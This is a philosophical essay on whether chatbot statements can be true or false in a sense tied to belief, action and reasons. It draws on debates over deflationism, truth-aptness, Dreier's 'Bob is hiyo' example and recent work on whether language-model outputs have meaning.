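# Whether AI Assertions Can Be True or False in a Sense Tied to Belief, Action and Reasons

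## What it means for a statement to be true or false

Philosophers call a sentence truth-apt if it can be true or false. "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" and "Abéché is the capital of Chad" are both truth-apt, though the second is false, while the command "Shut the door!" is not truth-apt. The term comes from older disputes, mostly about moral sentences, in which some philosophers deny that a speaker who calls a war wrong is stating anything that could be true or false. A similar dispute now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce sentences that look like ordinary statements, and people trust them, check them and complain about them as they would ordinary statements. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot says something true or false in the way a person does, by stating a belief that the person acts on and would revise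 given good reasons.

Suppose a geography teacher says the sentence about N'Djamena to a class, a chatbot prints it in answer to a pupil's question, and ants crawling over sand leave a track in the shape of those words. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) uses this sentence, including the ant example, to ask what it takes to make a statement. Four questions are easy to confuse here.

The sentence "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" is true because of what it means in English and because N'Djamena is the capital of Chad. It is true no matter who or what produced it.

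Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a false sentence to illustrate the question of whether a particular output has content, meaning that it says something is the case. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Ants at a picnic happen to trace the same words. Gödel proved incompleteness, so Luke has said something false about Peano. The ants have said nothing about anybody, although a passer-by can read their track as a sentence.

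Is an AI's output an assertion? To assert something is to put it forward as true and open to challenge. A teacher who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone uses meaningful words but asserts nothing.

The teacher can assert something true without believing it. She might be privately convinced that the capital of Chad is Abéché but still follow the textbook, which correctly gives it as N'Djamena.

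For a sincere teacher, the answer to every question is yes, while for the ants only the first answer is yes. The chatbot is the disputed case, and the answers may differ from question to question, since one can accept that its words have content and still deny that it asserts or believes anything.

The differences start to matter when something goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot prints "Abéché is the capital of Chad". One user concludes that the model said something false, another that it lied, and a third that it was not saying anything. The first complaint requires only that the output has content, and the obvious fix is better information. The second also requires the model to have beliefs, because a liar asserts one thing while believing another. Better information would not help, since on this diagnosis the model already has it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) observes that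 MASK, a test of whether models lie, assumes that testers can elicit a model's beliefs and judge its statements against them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the third diagnosis. If it is right, the other two complaints are both mistaken. A user could still rely on the chatbot as one relies on a thermometer, but would not be taking anyone's word for anything.

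### How a chatbot comes to print the sentence

A developer builds a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has a neural network repeatedly predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of human writing, and adjusts the network after its errors. As Mandelkern and Linzen describe it, the resulting system captures the statistical distribution of sequences of words in those texts. It will probably continue "The capital of Chad is" with "N'Djamena", because writers usually do. If the text is the opening of a comic story about a hopeless pupil in a geography quiz, a wrong city may be the better prediction. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further to complete the assistant's side of a dialogue with a user, often using human ratings to steer it towards helpful and correct answers.

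Much of the later argument depends on this difference. Williams and Bayne report a proposal by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that the outputs of an only pretrained model may have no function beyond being statistically probable, whereas the right fine-tuning can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences. If so, naming the wrong city is a malfunction in the assistant but not in the story-continuer. A further complication is who or what is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anyone who accepts this and asks what "the chatbot" believes has to decide whether the question is about the network or the character.

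### The truth schema

"N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" is true if N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, and not otherwise. Any declarative sentence yields a platitude of the same shape. Philosophers write the general pattern, or schema, like this:

"p" is true if and only if p.

The logician Alfred Tarski held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply every instance of the schema "'p' is true if and only if p". This requirement leaves open whether there is more to say about truth, and deflationists think there is not. They hold that "it is true that p" means little or nothing more than "p", so truth has no nature to discover.

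An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) makes the idea less strange than it sounds. Political history explains why Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and the physics of the solar system explains why the earth revolves around the sun. Once we have those two explanations, we don't need another to explain why both claims are true. Mammals, by contrast, share an ancestry that explains why they are all mammals. On this view, truths are more like games, since there is no common explanation of why chess and catch are both games.

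Deflationists say that the word "true" is useful because it lets people generalise. Suppose a pupil trusts the teacher completely but has no idea what she will say next. Without the word, the pupil would have to say that if she says that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, then it is, that if she says that birds are dinosaurs, then they are, and so on without end. "Everything she says is true" replaces the whole list. Deflationists disagree about the details. W. V. Quine and Hartry Field apply "true" to sentences, Paul Horwich applies it to propositions (what sentences express), and Frank Ramsey thought that one could do without the word altogether.

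The schema holds only if "p" means that p. In *Deflationism*, Bar-On and Simmons imagine a world where worms wriggle and crickets chirp, but where people use the words "Worms wriggle" to mean that crickets croak. The sentence "Worms wriggle" is false in that world, even though worms wriggle, because crickets there chirp rather than croak. Field accepts this and restricts the schema to sentences that already have an interpretation. A deflationist who does so needs an account of meaning that does not itself rely on truth, perhaps one about how people use a sentence and what they infer from it. Bar-On and Simmons doubt that such an account can succeed. Someone who understands a sentence and knows all the non-linguistic facts can work out whether it is true, and they find this mysterious unless understanding the sentence already includes knowing the condition under which it would be true. The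 dispute is open, but either way the schema does not help with the ants or the chatbot, because it applies only once somebody has settled that what they produce has a meaning.

### What substantive theories add

Older theories do give truth a nature. Correspondence theorists hold that a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. The belief that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad would correspond to a fact made up of N'Djamena, Chad and the relation of being the capital of. It has proved hard to explain what "corresponds" means. A later version drops facts and counts a sentence like this one as true if its predicate applies to what its name refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) recounts Field's 1972 argument, made before his deflationary period, that such a theory needs to explain what connects a word with its object. For the chatbot, it would need to explain what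 connects "N'Djamena" in the output with a city on the Chari river.

Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Pragmatists explain truth in terms of inquiry and practice. For C. S. Peirce, the truth is what inquiry ends in, and for William James, it is what is satisfactory to believe. These theories need not rule out true sentences from a machine without beliefs. On the modern form of the coherence theory, a proposition is true if the coherent believers believe it or are committed to it, so the beliefs of geographers can make the chatbot's sentence about N'Djamena true. All parties can therefore call that sentence true, as long as it means something.

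Deflationists and their opponents disagree about whether truth explains anything. Suppose Mary wants to get to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. If her belief is true, she will probably get there. If the party is on Southside Avenue, she probably won't. The truth of her belief therefore seems to explain her success, and Field, himself a deflationist, called explanations of this kind the source of "the most serious worry" about deflationism. The standard reply is that the explanation is complete without the word "true". Mary got to the party because she believed that it was at 1001 Northside Avenue and it was at 1001 Northside Avenue. On this view, "people with true beliefs tend to get what they want" merely generalizes over many such explanations.

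The reply is convincing for Mary's evening out, but less clearly so for a traveller who repeatedly succeeds by following an accurate map. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher argues that truth plays a systematic role in such success that case-by-case explanations miss, while Chase Wrenn thinks deflationists can explain systematic success better than their opponents can. Neither side disputes that Mary gets to the party because she is in a state that combines with her desire to send her down a particular street, and that being able to recite the address would not be enough on its own. This point matters more for chatbots than the disagreement about systematic success.

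### Belief by its causes and effects

On the functional account, that state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Its material is beside the point, much as a hard drive may be plastic or steel so long as it stores and returns data in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four causal links that philosophers often treat as characteristic. In the teacher's case they look like this:

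- She believes that Chad's capital is its largest city and that its largest city is N'Djamena. Thinking the two over leads her to believe that N'Djamena is the capital.
- Looking at things in good conditions gives her beliefs about them. She sees a red pin on the classroom map and comes to believe that the pin is red.
- She wants to visit the capital and believes that a flight to N'Djamena will take her there. Unless she has some stronger contrary desire, she forms the intention to take that flight.
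- When conditions favour sincerity, she says that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad.

The first two links run from evidence and reasoning to the belief, and the last two run from the belief to conduct. Brian Loar, one of the few functionalists to spell out the links, puts more weight on perception and action than on inference and assertion. This is a problem for anyone who would attribute beliefs to a chatbot on the basis of a conversation, because a conversation mostly shows the fourth link, assertion, and some of the first. This doesn't prove that the other links are missing. On the functional account, a machine can have beliefs whatever its hardware, but showing that it does requires evidence of much more than fluent statements.

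Functionalism about belief has rivals, though the views overlap and many functionalists also hold one of them. Representationalists hold that a belief requires an inner representation of what is believed. Dispositionalists look to patterns of actual and potential behaviour, and interpretationists ask whether an observer can make sense of the behaviour by attributing beliefs. Functionalism faces a harder problem if, as philosophers such as Ruth Millikan hold, what a state represents depends partly on what evolution or learning shaped it to do. Two states could then have the same present causes and effects but represent different things because their histories differ. For a language model, the relevant history would be its training.

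### Thin and rich truth-aptness

Commands can't be true or false, because putting "Shut the door!" in place of "p" in the schema produces gibberish. The simplest test of whether a sentence can be true or false is grammatical. A sentence passes if it is declarative in form and fits after "if" or "she believes that", but this test is too permissive. Bar-On and Simmons mention a logic teacher who writes "Fred has flat feet" on the board to introduce some notation, without having any particular Fred in mind, and someone practising "She sells sea-shells by the sea-shore". Both sentences pass the test, but neither can be true or false when used in that way.

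Crispin Wright and Paul Boghossian therefore also require that a sentence belong to a discourse with, in Wright's words, "firmly acknowledged standards of proper and improper use". Wright counts moral sentences as truth-apt because people who change their minds about whether a war is wrong do so within a framework of standards. His opponents protest that he is judging by appearances. Bar-On and Simmons object that tongue-twisters also have standards of proper use, and that a defendant who answers "No" under oath may commit perjury, though "No" is not a declarative sentence.

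A sentence has thin truth-aptness, the kind Wright's test is meant to identify, if it can be true or false merely because it has the grammar and rules of use of a statement. It has rich truth-aptness if it can be true or false as the expression of a belief that guides action and responds to reasons. The sincere teacher's remark has both kinds. The chatbot's sentence about N'Djamena has the grammar of a statement and belongs to geography, a discourse with well-known standards of correctness, so it takes little argument to show that it has the thin kind. Whether it has the rich kind depends on what goes on in the system that printed it.

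Deflationists about truth need not accept the thin notion of truth-aptness. The schema can exhaust what there is to say about truth even if a statement must meet demanding conditions before the schema applies to it. In *Minimalism and truth aptness*, Jackson, Oppy and Smith (1994) argue that these conditions are demanding, because they include a connection with belief.

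## The case of "Bob is hiyo": is the form of a statement enough?

The philosopher James Dreier (1996), in *Expressivist embeddings and minimalist truth*, invented a word to test whether the form of a statement, plus some rules for using it, is enough to make a sentence true or false. In his example, people call out "Hiyo Bob!" when they meet Bob and want his attention. Over time they start saying "Bob is hiyo" instead, for exactly the same purpose. The new sentence has the grammar of "Bob is tall", but its speaker is hailing Bob and isn't telling anybody anything about him.

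"Bob is hiyo" is a greeting to Bob in the form of a description. It has standards of proper use, since saying it to Alice or to an empty room would be a misuse. It also fits into longer sentences, such as "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about". So it seems to pass Crispin Wright's test for thin truth-aptness, which requires only declarative grammar and acknowledged standards of use. Yet it is hard to see what would make it true. "Hello, Bob" can be rude, badly timed or addressed to the wrong man, but it can't be false, and giving a greeting the form of a description doesn't obviously change that.

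### The dispute over moral sentences

Dreier was criticizing a shortcut in an old argument about morals. Non-cognitivists hold that someone who says "Lying is wrong" is not describing lying. In A. J. Ayer's version, she is expressing a feeling about lying and trying to arouse the same feeling in others, so her sentence is neither true nor false. Some philosophers take a similar view of conditionals. They hold that a speaker can properly assert "If it rains, they will cancel the match" under some conditions, but that there are no conditions under which it is true. *Minimalism and truth aptness* points out that defenders of both views usually argued from facts about ethics or conditionals, and rarely asked how their conclusions would fit with a theory of truth.

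The best-known difficulty for the moral version comes from Peter Geach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* discusses his example, which goes roughly like this:

- If it is bad to torment the cat, it is bad to get your little brother to torment it.
- It is bad to torment the cat.
- So it is bad to get your little brother to torment it.

The argument is plainly valid. A speaker who puts forward the second line may be expressing disapproval of tormenting the cat. But a person who enjoys tormenting cats can accept the first line, so the same words can't express disapproval there. If their meaning is simply the disapproval, it changes between the two lines, and the argument is invalid because it equivocates.

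Non-cognitivists have tried to solve this problem. Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that a conditional of this kind expresses approval of letting one disapproval follow upon another. Someone who accepts the two premises and doesn't disapprove of recruiting the little brother then has clashing attitudes. Critics reply that a clash of attitudes is not a contradiction. Negation is also a problem. Fred may fail to believe that murdering is wrong, believe that *not* murdering is wrong, or believe that murdering is not wrong, and these are three different states of mind. If believing something wrong is just disapproving of it, the first state is not disapproving of murdering and the second is disapproving of not murdering, but there is no state that corresponds to the third.

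Deflationism about truth seemed to offer a way around these difficulties. Daniel Stoljar and Paul Horwich suggested in 1993 that a non-cognitivist can use the truth schema. She can say that "Tormenting the cat is bad" is true if and only if tormenting the cat is bad, and this undemanding truth condition can serve as the sentence's meaning both when it stands alone and when it follows "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, the thought seems to be that it is enough if people may properly call the sentence true, it fits grammatically into longer sentences, and there are reasonably clear conditions for using it. "Bob is hiyo" was meant to show that this is not enough, because a theorist could say the same about a greeting.

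Wright used much the same ideas against the non-cognitivists. On Oppy's account in *Minimalism, Fiction and Ethical Truth*, the argument is that moral sentences meet both of Wright's conditions, so they are truth-apt and non-cognitivism is false. Geach had challenged non-cognitivists to explain how moral sentences work after "if". Sinclair notes in *The Moral Belief Problem* that a minimalist turns this challenge into a refutation by treating the mere appearance of a sentence after "if" as proof that it is truth-apt, and by linking truth-aptness with belief.

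Paul Boghossian's version is stronger, since he takes the conditions to be necessary as well as sufficient. Oppy thinks they are clearly not necessary. If someone is asked where Bob is and answers "In the garden", they have not produced a full declarative sentence, but they may well have said something false.

We should be suspicious that philosophers on opposite sides could get what they wanted so easily. Non-cognitivists and their opponents had argued for decades about the psychology of moral judgment. If the grammar of "wrong" settles whether moral statements can be true or false, that debate was irrelevant to the question.

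### Inferring a greeting

Dreier asks what "If a dingo is near, then Bob is hiyo" would mean. A theorist can supply the standard rule for "if", which lets a speaker who accepts the conditional and learns that a dingo is near move to "Bob is hiyo". But saying "Bob is hiyo" is a way of hailing Bob, and one can't conclude a hail from premises. Dreier concludes that the conditional has no intelligible meaning.

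The conditional about the dingo is just as odd in reverse. If "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" worked like an ordinary conditional, a speaker could hail Bob and conclude that there was a dingo nearby, though hailing Bob is no evidence about dingoes. Cian Dorr has raised a moral version of this worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. Suppose someone accepts that if an action is wrong, George will do it. She then comes to think that hitting Sam is wrong, and infers that George will hit Sam. If coming to think it wrong is only a change in her feelings, she has formed a belief about what George will do because her feelings changed, which looks like wishful thinking.

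Horwich was not persuaded by the point about inference. He agrees that "hiyo" is unintelligible, but asks what stops people from simply deciding to apply the usual rules of deduction to it. Kalderon (2006), in *Groundwork for a Nonconcessive Expressivism*, grants that a community could do this, but it could do the same with lines from Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", passing from "If 'tis brillig, the mome raths outgrabe" and "'Tis brillig" to "The mome raths outgrabe". The moves would have the form of inference, but nobody would have inferred anything. In a real inference, the truth of the premises rules out the falsity of the conclusion, so a person who accepts the premises can't consistently reject it, whereas greeting Bob doesn't rule anything out.

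Horwich instead thinks the problem is that "hiyo" doesn't produce the kind of disagreement that arises when one person accepts something and another accepts its negation. He suggests that contradictory beliefs conflict because they tend to produce contradictory desires. Kalderon isn't persuaded, because desires can conflict without anyone being right or wrong. If Bernice wants to hail Bob and Edgar wants her not to, their desires plainly conflict, but there is nothing that one of them is right about and the other wrong about.

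I think Kalderon has the stronger argument here, though "ruling out" can't be enough to make a sentence truth-apt either. R. M. Hare observed that "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" together lead to "Take an umbrella", much as the corresponding statements would. Commands can apparently stand in something close to logical relations, even though they are not true or false. So even a sentence with a proper place in reasoning may not be truth-apt.

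Wright's best defence is probably to require more discipline, so that a sentence is truth-apt only if speakers also have settled uses for its negation and for the longer sentences that contain it. Dreier's speakers have a use for "Bob is hiyo" but none, so far, for "Bob is not hiyo" or "I wonder whether Bob is hiyo", so this requirement would exclude "hiyo" as Dreier describes it.

But speakers might come to meet the stricter standard. They might begin to say "Bob is not hiyo" when nobody has greeted Bob yet, correct one another when somebody has, and send a child to find out whether Bob is hiyo. By then "hiyo" would mean something like "greeted", and "Bob is hiyo" could be true or false because people would be using it to tell each other what they believe has happened. A stricter discipline is harder to describe without mentioning belief. Philosophers still disagree about what else, if anything,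 a word like "hiyo" would need.

### The argument from belief

Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith make the connection with belief explicit in *Minimalism and truth aptness*. Their argument, which takes no side on whether truth itself is minimal, can be laid out in four lines:

1. A sentence is truth-apt only if speakers conventionally use it to give the content of a belief.
2. A state is a belief only if it behaves like one, by responding to evidence and by combining with desires to produce action.
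3. Neither a sentence's grammar nor the existence of rules for using it guarantees that speakers use it to express a state of that kind.
4. So truth-aptness takes more than grammar and rules.

The first line connects truth-aptness with belief, which we ordinarily take to go together. A truth-apt sentence describes things as being a certain way, and someone who accepts that they are that way believes it. The word "conventionally" matters because a sentence can be truth-apt even if nobody believes it. "Abéché is the capital of Chad" is truth-apt because English speakers have conventions for using such words, in such an arrangement, to say what they believe. "Bob is hiyo" fails here because a competent speaker is ready to say it when she intends to hail Bob, and an intention to hail somebody is not a belief about him.

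The second line is the functional account of belief from the previous section, or at least the part most philosophers would accept whatever else they think belief is. Measuring Bob could make someone give up the belief that he is tall, but no measurement bears on the state of a person about to hail him.

Moral sentences show why the third line is needed. Many philosophers think that judging an action wrong involves having some motivation against it. Many also follow David Hume in thinking that beliefs don't motivate anyone without a separate desire. If both claims are right, moral judgments are not beliefs, and on Jackson, Oppy and Smith's view moral sentences are not truth-apt. A cognitivist can deny either claim, for instance by pointing to the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong but doesn't care. This is an old and difficult dispute in moral psychology, and the grammar of moral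 sentences can't settle it. That seems to me a strength of the argument, because it explains why people were arguing about motivation, even though it doesn't establish whether non-cognitivism is true.

Boghossian thought that a deflationist about truth could not accept such a demanding view of truth-aptness, because any requirement on candidates for truth must rest on an account of the nature of truth, and deflationists say that truth has no nature. Richard Holton replies with a raffle analogy in a 2005 lecture handout. Nothing distinguishes the winning tickets from the losing ones except that somebody drew them, but winners and losers have in common that they are all raffle tickets. Similarly, there may be much to say about what makes something true-or-false even if there is nothing further to say about what makes it true.

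This combination leads to a contradiction if deflationists add, as they usually do, a schema for falsity, on which "p" is false if and only if not-p. If "Bob is hiyo" is neither true nor false, then Bob is not hiyo, since the sentence is not true, and it is not the case that Bob is not hiyo, since the sentence is not false. The obvious remedy is to apply the schemas only to truth-apt sentences, but Holton doubts that a deflationist can restrict them in this way. He also mentions another remedy, which is to avoid calling such sentences true, false or neither. A deflationist who applies "true" to propositions can more easily avoid the contradiction by saying that "Bob is hiyo" expresses no proposition, so there is nothing to be true or false. But the schema then doesn't help us work out which sentences express propositions, which is the question that Jackson, Oppy and Smith want to answer by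 way of belief.

### Deflating belief as well

One way to resist the argument is to accept that truth-apt sentences express beliefs but require very little for belief. Horwich says that a competent speaker who accepts a sentence believes its content. If so, people who accept "Bob is hiyo" believe that Bob is hiyo, and requiring truth-apt sentences to express beliefs does not exclude this sentence or any other.

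Kalderon objects that Horwich relies on two senses of "accepts". In a thin sense, to accept a sentence is to complete a move in a language game of any kind. We can stipulate that people accept "Bob is hiyo", or any line of "Jabberwocky", in this sense. In a more substantial sense, to accept a sentence is to be prepared to reject what is incompatible with it. Only this kind of acceptance implies belief, and we cannot stipulate that people have it. Horwich needs the thin sense to make up rules for "hiyo" freely, but he needs the substantial sense to infer belief from acceptance.

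A simpler difficulty is that even if we agree to use "belief" in the thin way, some people will still be in states that respond to evidence and guide their actions, while others will only be playing a verbal game. We would need a new word for the first group, and could then use it to ask Jackson, Oppy and Smith's question again. Dreier later called the general problem "creeping minimalism". Once a philosopher has deflated truth, she can also deflate belief, fact and property, until non-cognitivists and their opponents say all the same things. To distinguish the two sides, he proposes asking what explains a person's making a judgment, since they may still disagree about that when they agree on everything else.

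A deflationary account of truth also gives no one a reason to deflate belief. O'Leary-Hawthorne and Oppy, in *Minimalism And Truth*, describe a radical deflationist who holds that the concept of truth contributes nothing to our grasp of other concepts. She can still agree that to believe something is to be committed to its truth. For her, this platitude may teach us something about truth, but what we know about belief comes from elsewhere, just as "Bachelors are unmarried men" may teach someone what a bachelor is but not what a man is. Her view of truth therefore allows a substantial account of belief.

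### Does assertion depend on truth?

Perhaps the weak point is assertion. Truth-apt sentences seem to be the ones people use to make assertions, and sincere assertions seem to express beliefs. Robert Brandom writes that everyone should agree that to assert a sentence is to put it forward as true. Howat, in *Constituting Assertion*, quotes this along with Bar-On and Simmons's claim that nobody can understand assertion without the notion of truth. If they are right, truth helps to explain assertion after all, and the deflationist has a problem even before she considers belief.

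Armour-Garb and Woodbridge (2023), in *Answering the conceptual challenge*, offer deflationists several responses. Deflationists can treat assertion as basic, much as Timothy Williamson treats knowledge, and deny that it needs explaining in terms of truth or anything else. Or they can analyse assertion without mentioning truth. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge extend the same strategies to belief.

We can say a lot about assertion without using the word "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who has good evidence that snow is green and sincerely asserts that it is. She can still be criticised, because snow is not green. We need "true" only to generalise over such cases.

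Wright thinks this leaves something out. If "The number of stars is even" is not true, then its negation is true, but a person who has no warrant to assert the sentence doesn't thereby have warrant to assert its negation. So truth and warrant differ, and Wright concludes that truth is a further norm, which deflationists can't accommodate. Hartry Field and Horwich reply that people can want to say that the number of stars is even only if it is even, and so on for every other sentence, and that "true" merely sums up these wants. Huw Price thinks that Horwich wins this exchange, but that truth is still normative, for reasons that Wright didn't correctly identify.

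It doesn't matter much here who is right, because "Bob is hiyo" is a greeting on any of these accounts. Even if deflationists succeed, and we can understand assertion without first understanding truth, it wouldn't follow that assertion is easy or that anything with the right grammar counts. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge note that someone who takes assertion as basic may still regard it as a substantial matter.

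### Could truth be thicker in some subjects than in others?

Wright is more conciliatory. He allows that truth, and perhaps truth-aptness, may be more robust in some areas of discourse than in others. In the least robust areas, a sentence is true if it is "superassertable", meaning roughly that some state of information warrants it and no improvement in that information would remove the warrant. This might be so for comedy but not for geography. In later work he allows that in areas that are only minimally truth-apt, two people can disagree without either being at fault, as they might over "Sushi is delicious". Such a minimalist can agree with Jackson, Oppy and Smith that some sentences are tied to more than grammar and rules, but insist that others are true or false without that tie.

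One of Oppy's objections uses the sentence "The teacher has an even number of hairs, and nobody will ever have good grounds for thinking so." The sentence may well be true, but nobody could ever have good grounds, or warrant, for asserting it, since grounds for the whole would include grounds for the first half, and would make the second half false. So truth and warrant differ wherever speakers can build sentences of this kind. Wright answers that they can't build them in the areas he has in mind, because a remark about what people will have grounds for is not a joke or a moral judgment. Oppy disagrees, at least about morals, because he thinks that someone who says nobody will ever have a warrant for "Murder is wrong" has taken a moral stand.

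His objection about reference bears more directly on "hiyo". A sentence like "Bob is tall" is true just in case the person it names has the property that its predicate expresses. If good grammar and settled usage make "Bob is hiyo" truth-apt, they presumably also give "hiyo" a property to express. We could invent a property of being hiyo, but then any community could create new properties just by changing how it uses its greetings. Wright wants to avoid this. Oppy argues that Wright can do so only by using the methods of non-cognitivists and of error theorists, who hold that the statements in some area are systematically false, and that these are the positions Wright meant to eliminate.

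It is also unclear why the variation should be in truth at all. Williamson and others have suggested that there is one kind of truth and many subject matters. Arguments about sushi may go differently from arguments about the capital of Chad just because the topics are different.

### From the sentence to the act

Wright's proposal is of little use in the dispute about chatbots, because the variation he describes is between subject matters, such as geography and comedy. A geography teacher and a chatbot can produce the same sentence about the same city, so subject matter can't explain any difference between them.

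Jackson, Oppy and Smith's test does not separate the two either. It concerns what speakers conventionally use a sentence for, and English speakers use "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to say what they believe about Chad. The sentence passes because of what people do with it, so it passes even when a chatbot, a parrot or a printing press produces it. Applied to sentences, the test is no harder for a machine to pass than Wright's, even though it refers to belief.

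The answer depends partly on what kind of thing we take to be true or false. Oppy assigns truth-aptness to the production of a sentence in a possible context, but notes that others assign it to sentences, statements, propositions or beliefs. Stephen Barker describes a similar choice between the classical view, on which a truth-apt sentence represents something as being so whether or not anyone asserts it, and a rival view, on which only asserted sentences are truth-apt. The chatbot's sentence is an easy case on the classical view, but on the rival view we would first have to know whether the chatbot had asserted anything.

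It seems best to ask separately whether a sentence is truth-apt and whether an act is. A sentence is truth-apt if speakers conventionally use it to give the content of a belief. An act is truth-apt if the person performing it thereby puts forward a content as the way things are. A teacher who tests a microphone with "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" utters a truth-apt sentence without performing a truth-apt act. A witness who nods when a lawyer asks whether she saw the defendant performs a truth-apt act without uttering a sentence. When Dreier's speakers say "Bob is hiyo", neither the sentence nor the act is truth-apt.

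Even a truth-apt act doesn't guarantee the belief that normally accompanies it. Richard Joyce points out that a person can apologise without feeling sorry, because the words conventionally express regret whoever says them. But we wouldn't say that such a person *is* sorry. Similarly, a lying teacher lacks the belief that her words conventionally express. Rich truth-aptness therefore also depends on whether whoever or whatever produced the sentence made an assertion, and whether there was a state behind it that responds to evidence and guides action.

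A chatbot trained on the writings of Dreier's community would learn to print "Bob is hiyo" at the right moments. With enough examples, it could also learn to follow "If a dingo is near, then Bob is hiyo" and "A dingo is near" with "Bob is hiyo", and it could do as well with "Jabberwocky". Good grammar and well-regulated use would come from the text in each case, so they can't show whether the same system is doing anything more when it prints a sentence about Chad. Its sentence about N'Djamena might come from a state that would change if it read about a new capital, and that would lead it to book a flight to the right city. We would have to study the system to find out, since the sentence would look the same either way.

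All this assumes that a chatbot's output is a use of the English sentence, which *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies.

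## A chatbot coins a name: do its words have meaning?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) prompted GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name, so that the user could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", an 18th-century figure who played a critical role in the French Revolution, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The obvious guess is that Starlight is Robespierre.

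If the guess is right, the text is a true claim about how Robespierre died, under a name nobody had given him before. If "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, the text makes no claim about anyone's death. It then has no content that could be true or false, so it is not even thinly truth-apt. Existing names raise the same worry. A teacher can say something true with "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad", but it doesn't follow that a chatbot is using that sentence when it prints the same letters, any more than it follows that the ants are using it.

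### Meaning by inheritance

Perhaps a chatbot's text has meaning because the human text it draws on does. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this idea bibliotechnism. Bibliotechnists hold that a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its output, like a photocopy, can have only derivative meaning. If a page from a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still means that Shakespeare was born in 1564, even though nobody intended to copy it.

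Unlike a photocopier, a chatbot often prints sentences that nobody has written before. To deal with this, Lederman and Mahowald start from two much simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from a library of human texts. Every "Shakespeare" it prints is a copy of somebody's "Shakespeare", and so refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the whole string means nothing, because the words came together by accident, like sand blown into the shape of a sentence. The second program takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it with another name. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and therefore has content, even if no human being has ever considered it. Unlike the first program, this one reliably preserves the structure of the sentence it started from.

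Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. They call a string intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a model's sentences inherit from the training data both the meanings of single words and the "glue" that holds them together. A chatbot that prints "Abéché is the capital of Chad" has still put inherited words together intelligibly, even though the sentence is false.

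"Marion Starlight" doesn't fit this account, because nobody in the training data used that name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald describe a case they think is even harder, though they don't report testing it. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and then uses those names to describe the picture. Nobody could have referred to these parts earlier, because they didn't exist.

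A bibliotechnist can look for another point where people supply the reference. It might come from the raters who help to fine-tune the model, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such fine-tuning could play the game well enough too. It might come from the developers, but one team could build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced names that referred. The user's intentions in writing the prompt can't supply the reference either, since a random generator could have produced the same prompt. That leaves the reader, whom Lederman and Mahowald consider the bibliotechnist's best hope. But readers can find meaning almost anywhere. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on the nights before rain, an English speaker could learn about the weather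 from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

These rebuttals rest on intuitions about strange cases, and a determined bibliotechnist could reject some of those intuitions. She could also say that most chatbot text is meaningful but newly coined names are not. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this position, but they put more effort into a bolder solution. On the standard view, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone, so perhaps GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre. They defend this idea by appealing to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

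### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye also think that meaning depends on intentions, but in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* they draw the opposite conclusion:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if it comes from certain kinds of intention.
2. Language models don't have intentions of those kinds.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

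Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that Sita has said something false. Yet the sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment, as her hearers would naturally take it. So her intention seems to settle what the word means.

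They then extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. Any string of marks has endlessly many possible interpretations. The conventions of English select one, but something must determine whether a speaker is following those conventions. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. The intention need not be conscious. For Sita, it is enough that her thought about a flying mammal explains why she says "bat".

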